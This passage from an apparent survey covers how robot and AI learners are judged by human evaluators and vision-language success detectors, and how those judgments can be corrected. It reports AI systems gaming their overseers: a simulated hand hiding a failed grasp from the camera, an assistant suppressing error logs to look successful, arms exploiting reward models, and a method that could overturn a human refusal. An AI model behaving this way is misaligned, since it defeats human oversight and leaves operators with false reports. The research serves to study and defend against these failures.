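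The evaluators' trust was also reasonable at first. Before training, about 30 of every 35 clips that looked like a grasp showed a real one. After training, only 30 of about 90 did, and an evaluator could not have seen from the screen that the odds had changed.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as depending on the state of the human, the interface and the agent. Rest breaks and shift limits change the human's state. OpenAI changed the interface by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth more easily, which it said dealt with "this particular problem". The repair was sensible, but somebody had to notice the trick first, and the lines wouldn't necessarily expose a different one, such as a loose grip hidden behind the fingers.

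### When evaluators see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Their evaluator sees an observation *o*, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief *B* about which sequence of events *s* produced it. Each sequence has a true value *G*(*s*). The evaluator judges by the average value of everything that might have happened:

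*G*_obs = sum over *s* of *B*(*s* | *o*)·*G*(*s*)

If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observation, ordinary training favours the policy with the highest average *G*_obs. This policy's results look best, but they may not actually be the best.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the truly best policy and leads the evaluator to overestimate its results more. It shows *overjustification* if it leads the evaluator to underestimate its results less than the best policy would, but gets worse results. They prove that if training favours a policy that isn't the best, and doesn't also favour the best one, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures.

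The hand is a case of deceptive inflation. The word "deceptive" requires no intention, because the definition only compares scores and errors. The hand could have learned its pose without representing the evaluator, since movements that blocked the view earned higher scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes systems "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks", a phrase that may suggest more planning than the hand needed.

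In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a toolkit called CUDA. Success is worth another 10 points and failure costs 5. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA may mean that it stopped after the driver or that it hid a failure. Suppose that the installation works half the time and that hiding a failure costs another 5 points:

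| What the assistant does | True average | Apparent average if the evaluator suspects hiding at 20% | Apparent average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The assistant that hides errors succeeds half the time, for a total of 11. When it fails, the true total is −9, but the evaluator sees only that the driver was installed. At 20% suspicion, the evaluator values that log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. The apparent average is therefore 5, the highest in its column, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Above 50% suspicion, training no longer favors hiding them.

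More suspicion doesn't always help, though. If CUDA would install only 20% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the driver. An evaluator with 60% suspicion penalizes that silence so heavily that training leads the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail visibly. This is overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant prints a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation worked. A robot hand with the same problem might hold every object up to the camera before putting it away.

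A learning method can also account for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training had chosen a bad policy. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation, which is a demanding requirement outside a toy example. Even with that knowledge, some feedback fits several different goals equally well.

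### How robots' successes are judged in 2026

Researchers still use human judges, including operators who stand beside the robot and mark each attempt. Someone in the room can look from another side, but a person with only a video often can't tell what happened. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person reviewed 200 robot clips that hobbyists and researchers had posted and found 65 too unclear to label.

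Because human review is slow, many projects now replace it with a *success detector*, a model that takes the instruction and a recording of the robot and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. Some detectors are general *vision-language models*, which process both images and text, and others have extra training on robot videos. Projects use the results to reward robots during training, filter training data and rank robot policies.

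*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, in which success depends on small parts making contact. All five detectors trained specifically to spot robot failures did worse than the general models they came from, though two did only slightly worse.

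Newer models are very accurate on some robots. In Chen's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% accuracy on recordings of one type of low-cost arm, using four frames from each, but only 77.8% on eight sets of recordings from other laboratories, robots and camera positions. Chen's own detector fell from 95.2% to 78.2%. A detector's accuracy on one robot therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

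Balanced accuracy equals (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2, so the difference *t* − *f* in the approval identity is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the difference is 0.54, so a robot that improved its success rate from 60% to 95% would gain only 19 percentage points on the detector's count instead of 35. At 0.60, it would gain seven.

The errors also lean towards reporting success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the strongest models and found that it tended to describe a scene as unclear and then answer "success" anyway. In one recording, a robot's gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes seemed to be in its grip from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. A second camera would probably have shown a human evaluator that OpenAI's simulated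 hand wasn't grasping the object, but it doesn't help a detector that fails to compare the views.

A stricter threshold for success and more closely cropped recordings reduce some of these errors. *VLAW* (2026) describes a detector that reported success too often when it answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the detector gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 made false positives much rarer. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the recordings to the area that decided the outcome, which raised their best detector's score by 2.3 points.

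### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time could still be useful, unless training makes the robot do more of what the detector misjudges. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that this can happen. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates videos of robots. After training, the arm opened the right drawer more often, but it also failed more often by opening a different one. Both rates rose by between 10 and 11 percentage points.

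They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcomes from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores on altered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In the simulation, before training, Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average than wrong-drawer failures, at 0.64 and 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Luo and colleagues show that under mild training, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Opening any drawer scored higher than achieving nothing, so the arm opened the right drawer more often, and the wrong one too. Similarly, a pose that looked like a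 grasp would score higher than an obvious miss.

Unlike the hand's failure, the arm's was in plain view, but the reward model still barely distinguished the open drawer from the right one. The usual checks would have missed the problem too, since the success rate was rising and Robometer was good at separating successes from failures overall.

Luo and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the images, as OpenAI had done. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, but the resulting policies also worked on the real arm.

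Other researchers have found more extreme cases. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores earned more and more reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, learning failed mainly because robots found behaviour that looked like progress. Missed successes seem to do less harm than false positives, which damaged learning more in the simulated games of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024).

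### Learning only when to ask

The hand and the arm learned which movements to make, whereas a competence-aware system learns how much supervision it needs. It learns no new skills, so it can't develop a new pose that hides its failures.

However, it can still favour situations in which its existing failures are hard to see. Suppose a robot with fixed skills may work unsupervised on any kind of object for which people override fewer than 5% of its attempts:

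| | Boxes | Drinking glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail or would fail | 10% | 40% |
| Share of these that the watcher notices | 100% | 5% |
| Override rate | 10% | 2% |
| Result | Stays supervised | Works alone |

Because the robot's hand blocks the watcher's view of the glasses, the robot ends up handling them alone, though it handles them much worse than the boxes. Learning when to ask can't raise the failure rate for glasses above 40%. A policy trained on the watcher's reactions could do more damage by turning its visible failures with boxes into hidden ones.

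Many systems fall between these two cases because they also choose among actions they already know. Luo and colleagues tested a selector that could only pick from 24 fixed random inputs to a frozen policy. Even so, wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of 20 training runs. A competence-aware planner similarly chooses among routes and actions. The costs that can make it prefer lenient operators can also lead it towards failures that people overlook, especially if its domain model omits those failures.

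The protection disappears if engineers later retrain the robot's grasp on the attempts that nobody interrupted, hidden failures included.

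## Checking approvals against what happened

A robot can learn to predict its own failures instead of learning from approvals. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues built one that does, which they describe in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021). Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the competence-aware system, but here "competence" means the robot's chance of travelling a stretch of route without failing, which is close to technical competence.

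### A robot that predicts its own failures

The robot uses a pair of ordinary cameras to judge how far away things are. Blank walls and shiny floors confuse them, so it may drive into an obstacle it missed or stop for one that isn't there. It learns to expect such failures in three steps:

1. During training, the robot also carries a depth camera, which measures distance more reliably. Wherever the two disagree, the ordinary cameras were wrong, and a neural network learns what those parts of the picture look like.
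2. A human operator signals each time the robot collides with something or gets stuck. A second network learns which of the suspicious parts of the picture tend to come shortly before a failure.
3. In a new building, the robot uses both networks to estimate the chance of failure on each stretch of its map. It then plans the route with the lowest expected cost, counting both travel time and the cost of recovering from failures.

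The second step still relies on the operator, who reports what happened instead of deciding what the robot may do. Any failure the operator misses goes unrecorded, as it would in a log of overrides.

Each time the robot looks at a stretch of route, it updates its estimate with

*l*_new = *l*_old + log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) − *l*₀

Here *r* is the chance of failure that the networks infer from the latest images, and *l* is the robot's overall estimate in log odds, which starts at *l*₀. Suppose the robot's initial estimate is 1% and the networks infer 50% from each of two looks. The overall estimate rises to 50% after the first look and 99% after the second, so the robot can decide to avoid a corridor before it has ever failed there. But the formula treats the two looks as separate evidence, and a second look at the same shiny floor may add very little.

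Rabiee and colleagues compared this robot with one that counted its past failures on each stretch of the map:

| Test | Tasks | Completed when predicting failures | Completed when counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |

Both robots learned from outcomes, but the second could learn to avoid a place only after failing there. The networks correctly predicted more than 70% of failures in a simulated city that was not in their training data. Most of their mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from those in the training data. The real-robot tests were small, and the networks learned to predict errors in only one part of the robot's perception, the depth estimator.

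The first step needs no human labels. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, drove a robot more than 1.4 km indoors and outdoors and compared its stereo vision with a depth sensor on about six million small image patches. Each comparison showed whether the vision system had correctly detected an obstacle, missed one, reported one that wasn't there, or correctly reported a clear path. A network trained to predict these four results was more than 96% accurate on the 70% of cases where it was most confident, about six percentage points better than on all cases. Engineers can then copy the network to robots that don't have the expensive sensor.

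The depth sensor provides a check on the cameras, as a record of outcomes could for a supervisor's approvals. The sensor in this experiment worked poorly in strong sunlight, so the outdoor data came from times with little of it. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, generalize the method to any perception system whose output the robot can check against its other sensors or against what it saw a moment earlier. The method can't reveal a hazard that none of the sensors detect, such as black ice.

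A robot can use such predictions without consulting anyone. The vehicle in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) rejects paths through areas where its vision is probably unreliable. If no safe path remains, it backs up and turns away.

### Solving for the success rate

An operator who already has a log of approvals doesn't have to discard it. The approval identity can be rearranged to give the success rate:

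*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The log contains the approval rate *a*. To estimate *t* and *f*, the operator gives the supervisor test cases with known answers, such as requests to push doors that somebody has already tried. The share of good requests that the supervisor approves estimates *t*, and the share of bad ones estimates *f*.

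For the weak robot with the lenient supervisor, *a* is 0.96, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0.90, so *p* is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.60. The correction recovers the true success rate from an approval rate that was 36 points too high. But it depends heavily on *f*:

| Estimate of *f* | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | −0.33 |

An error of two points in *f* changes the result by seven to ten points, and an error of seven points produces an impossible result. The formula divides by *t* − *f*, which is small when the supervisor approves failures nearly as often as successes, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If *t* equals *f*, the formula divides by zero. With the strict supervisor, whose *f* is 0.20, the same two-point error changes the result by only about a tenth of a point.

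Lee and colleagues give a formula for the approximate variance of the estimate, which in this notation is

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of ordinary requests, *m*₀ the number of bad test cases and *m*₁ the number of good ones. Suppose there are 10,000 requests and 100 bad test cases, and *t* is known to be 1. The standard error is then about 12 percentage points with the lenient supervisor and about a third of a point with the strict one. More ordinary requests would hardly help with the lenient supervisor, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from *f*. Estimating this supervisor's *f* to within two points, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 860 bad test cases.

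Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small batch of test cases, perhaps ten good and ten bad, and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. If the supervisor almost never refuses a good request, most of the additional cases should be bad ones.

### Test cases that resemble real failures

Anthropic's planted commands were test cases of this kind. The testers didn't know about them, which matters because people who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they measure how often people approve obvious failures. Subtle failures can be much harder to catch, as Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment showed.

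With the error rates from that experiment, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would have an approval rate of 93.8% if its supervisor approved every good request and 69% of bad ones, all of them subtle failures. If the operator tested the supervisor only with easy cases and measured an *f* of 0.18, the formula would give a success rate of 92%, barely lower than the uncorrected figure.

Old test results can also mislead when the robot changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a *t* − *f* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using a single set of error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations, a large enough mismatch between the two models made the corrected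 comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

The same could happen with a robot. Suppose engineers update the weak robot and its success rate falls from 60% to 50%, but its failures become harder to see, so *f* rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The approval rate rises to 97%. With the old value of *f*, the formula gives a success rate of 70%, so the update seems to have raised the success rate by ten points instead of lowering it by ten.

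Fiedler recommends estimating *t* − *f* separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. For robots, that means retesting the supervisor after each major update. The simulated hand is an extreme case because the training itself raised *f*.

### Auditing approved actions

With a lenient supervisor, it is usually better to check the outcomes of a random sample of approvals, because nearly every request goes ahead and has an outcome to check. If the operator of the weak robot audits 100 approved attempts, they should find that about 62 or 63 succeeded, because 60 of every 96 do. Multiplying this 62.5% success rate by the 96% approval rate gives 60%, the share of all requests that were approved and succeeded.

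The other 4% were refused, and the audit doesn't show whether they would have succeeded. The success rate is 60% if all would have failed and 64% if all would have succeeded. Chance adds a standard error of about five points, less than half that of the correction with 100 bad test cases. The audit also doesn't require anyone to invent realistic failures.

The sample has to be random, unlike Uber's reviews of its operators' videos, which usually followed a complaint. Whoever checks the outcome should do so before seeing the supervisor's answer, since an approval could make a doubtful result look like a success.

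Audits are poor at finding rare failures. If 300 audited attempts all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a robot handling doors, but a car that hit a pedestrian on one trip in 100 would be far too dangerous. To find rare and serious failures, testers have to create the dangerous situation deliberately, preferably on a closed course or in simulation.

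An audit can also use the whole approval log. Fiedler tested a method called PPI++, which starts with the success rate in a sample of labelled cases and adjusts it if the approval rate in the sample differs from the rate in the full log. It sizes the adjustment to reduce the variance, so it relies less on approvals when they predict success poorly. In his simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even with poor judges. For a robot, the labelled sample would have to include refused requests, whose outcomes are harder to get.

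### Several judges

Sometimes nobody can find out the true answer, but several people have judged the same cases. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each person's error rates in this situation, with patients' medical records as the application. Applied to robots, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer as a first guess about whether each action succeeded.
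2. Estimate how often each judge approves the successes and the failures, using these guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to the judges who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat until the results stop changing.

Weighting supervisors' votes by accuracy, as estimated from their agreement with one another, can prevent two careless supervisors from always outvoting a careful one. The standard version of this method assumes that supervisors make mistakes independently, given the true answer. If three supervisors each miss 20% of failures independently, all three miss the same failure less than 1% of the time. If they miss the same failures because they all watch the same badly placed camera, all three miss it 20% of the time. Their agreement then makes them look accurate, and the method cannot detect the mistake. Supervisors with different views, such as one at a screen and one in the room,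 would be more useful than several more people at the screen.

### Feedback with a known error rate

Robots that learn from praise and criticism can also allow for mistakes. In Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, the learner hears "right" or "wrong" after its actions. The designers set a number *C*, the *consistency* of the feedback, which is the probability that a label is correct. If an action has received *d* more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

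*C*^*d* / (*C*^*d* + (1 − *C*)^*d*)

At a consistency of 0.8, three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones make the learner 98% sure. At 0.55, the same lead makes it only 65% sure, and at 0.5 the labels have no effect.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human. When the true consistency was 0.8, a learner that assumed it was 0.55 gained almost nothing from the feedback. A learner that assumed perfect feedback did well in these games, although they warn that overestimating consistency can lead to bad behaviour, especially when feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead has the learner estimate each trainer's consistency as it learns. Its simulations illustrate that a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, once the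 learner knows to reverse the labels.

A single consistency figure describes a lenient supervisor badly. The weak robot's supervisor approves every good request and 90% of bad ones, so a refusal proves that an action is bad, while an approval is only weak evidence that it is good. Overall, 64% of the supervisor's answers are correct. A learner that set *C* to 0.64 would wrongly conclude from one refusal that the action still had a 36% chance of being good. Estimating *t* and *f* separately would capture the difference between refusals and approvals.

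Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how much error such learning can tolerate. A simulated robot learned to sort objects or find its way through a maze from "correct" and "wrong" labels, which a program gave after every action. Each label had a fixed chance of being wrong. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of training sessions succeeded:

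| Share of labels that were wrong | Object sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | Never learned | Never learned |

Errors slowed learning considerably, but the robot still learned both tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, the labels were no better than coin tosses. Najar and colleagues conclude that feedback works as long as the teacher is right most of the time. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports a method that learns from feedback with up to 40% noise.

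These errors were equally likely at every step. If a robot tries the same action 50 times and 30% of the labels are wrong at random, it will receive about 35 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, so the majority will be correct. Suppose instead that a supervisor labels 1,000 actions and mislabels only the 50 that involve glass doors. The supervisor's overall error rate is just 5%. The robot will handle everything else well but learn the wrong behavior around glass doors. With a consistency of 0.8, ten mistaken "right" labels would lead the Policy Shaping learner to calculate a probability above 99.999% that a bad action was good.

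For feedback to work, the labels have to be right more often than wrong in each kind of situation, and their average accuracy over all situations doesn't show whether they are. Most of the human errors that matter here are concentrated in particular kinds of situation. The simulated hand's evaluators accepted one pose, and the emissions workers missed one kind of mistake.

### Feedback that is wrong in particular places

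*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents REPaIR, a method for handling feedback that can be reliable in some situations and wrong in others. REPaIR compares the feedback with how the whole task turned out. For every combination of situation, action and label, it records the highest total reward the robot has earned in any attempt that included that combination. If a teacher called an action "wrong" but it was part of one of the best attempts so far, REPaIR treats the label as doubtful. It keeps labels it rates as reliable, discards doubtful ones and reverses those it rates as least reliable.

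The researchers tested REPaIR in a simulated task of putting objects into bins, with feedback that was wrong in randomly chosen situations. They added it to three existing learning methods and compared the results with those methods alone, at a range of settings for how much to trust the teacher. REPaIR did at least as well as most of these settings at nearly every level of feedback quality. When the feedback was perfect, however, two of the three methods usually did better without it. That seems an acceptable drawback when nobody knows in advance how good the feedback is.

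REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm learning to pick up a cup. The feedback came from a camera system, which couldn't detect the cup when the arm blocked its view. This made good movements look bad, the reverse of the problem with OpenAI's simulated hand. The robot's gripper provided a better measure of success, because if it can't close fully, there is something in it. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with only five runs of each method, the differences were not statistically significant.

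This result depends on the gripper sensor. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that without a correct reward or other information, a robot with an imperfect teacher can't determine what behaviour people want. REPaIR can therefore correct approvals only where the robot already has a trustworthy way to measure success. Feedback is still useful in those cases because it can speed up learning when rewards are rare.

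### Actions that never finish

All these checks are harder to apply to refusals, since a refused action has no outcome. Where failure is harmless, the operator can have the robot try a random sample of the refused actions anyway. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 requests at doors. An audit of the 900 approved ones suggests that 850 succeeded, and a trial of some of the 100 refused ones suggests that 70 would have:

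| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 850 | 50 |
| Refused | 70 | 30 |

The success rate is then 92%. The table also gives the supervisor's error rates without separate test cases, with *t* at 92% (850 of 920) and *f* at 63% (50 of 80). But nobody should carry out a refused request to pull into oncoming traffic just to check whether the refusal was right. For dangerous actions, the success rate may have to remain a range, which widens as the supervisor refuses more often.

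Overrides raise a similar problem, and researchers sometimes simply assume that an override was necessary. *Introspective Perception* (2016) measured how far a drone flew among trees before a pilot had to take over to prevent "an inevitable crash". The pilot was probably right most of the time, but the measure still depends on the pilot's judgment, since checking it would have meant risking expensive crashes.

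Developers of driverless cars can replay a recorded scene in simulation to estimate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. This puts nobody at risk and can show that an override was unnecessary, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulation represents the car, its sensors and everyone else on the road. For example, a pedestrian who stepped back because the driver braked might otherwise have kept walking, and the recording can't show that. In the Amherst simulation, every turn at an intersection succeeds, so replaying an override there would always classify it as a false refusal, even if a real car would have hit someone. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so they are better evidence about Volvo's braking system than about what the car would have detected that night.

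A failure can also be hidden, or show up only after the outcome is logged. A robot may deliver a parcel on time with a broken vase inside, and a coding agent may delete a file that nobody needs until next month. A same-day audit would count both as successes. The operator can wait longer before recording the outcome, or collect later complaints and returns, but then the robot learns more slowly. The right delay depends on the task, and for some failures no practical delay is long enough.

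### Refusals that aren't about success

Even a perfect record of outcomes would leave out some of what a robot needs to know. A supervisor may refuse a request because the law forbids the action, because a passenger is frightened or because it would be rude to push past people in a corridor. The action would have succeeded, so the calculations above count the refusal as an error, which lowers *t*. This is right for estimating the success rate, but it would be a serious mistake for the robot to ignore the refusal.

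REPaIR could make this mistake if a designer used it for permissions. If cutting through a private office was the fastest delivery route, and the reward counted only speed, the method could treat the occupant's "no" as unreliable and change it to a "yes". Designers can penalize entering private offices, but only if they think of it in advance. Human refusals are valuable partly because they cover things that nobody wrote into the reward.

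Limits set by people can also cover hazards the robot can't sense, and Basich and colleagues warn that testing before deployment can make a system look more competent than it is. Both are good reasons not to replace permission with a measured success rate.

### Keeping two estimates

A robot can avoid this choice by estimating success and permission separately. It learns the first from outcomes, audits and its own sensors, and the second from approvals, refusals and overrides. In a hypothetical example:

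| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of permission | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push door in a quiet corridor | 98% | 97% | Goes ahead alone |
| Driving past a school | 99% | 2% | Hands over to a person |
| Picking up a drinking glass | 60% | 98% | Stays supervised and reports the mismatch |
| Pull door | 1% | 5% | Takes another route |

A robot with only the permission estimate would handle the glasses alone, and one with only the success estimate would drive past the school. The third row also helps the operator, because frequent failures under a supervisor who rarely objects are good evidence of false approvals. The second row may reflect an overcautious supervisor or, as here, a rule unrelated to skill. The robot can't distinguish between these causes, but a person can investigate.

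Griffith and colleagues' learner keeps two estimates of which action is best, one from the game's rewards and one from human feedback, and multiplies them to choose what to do. This works well when the feedback is advice about how to win, but it is unsuitable for permission, because strong evidence from rewards can outweigh a refusal. For example, if the rewards favour overtaking over waiting by 90% to 10% and the feedback favours waiting by 80% to 20%, the learner still overtakes about 69% of the time. If the feedback means that overtaking is illegal, the learner should not overtake, whatever the rewards are.

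The competence-aware system is closer to what is needed because it already keeps its domain model separate from its feedback model and treats permission as a hard limit. But it lacks a way to update the domain model from experience. Rabiee and colleagues' robot does this by revising the chance of failure on each stretch of its map as it travels, though it has no model of what people allow. Since both systems plan by minimizing expected cost, an engineer could plausibly feed the robot's failure predictions into the competence-aware system.

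In the earlier example of the inattentive supervisor, this would matter most when the designers had overlooked the hazard. The low override rate would still make the car look safe to leave alone, but each failure the car detected would raise the predicted cost of leaving it alone. If a failure cost 100 and a human driver cost 10, the planner would prefer to hand over control once the estimated failure rate passed 10%. The car would have to experience some failures first, unless its sensors recognized the danger in advance.
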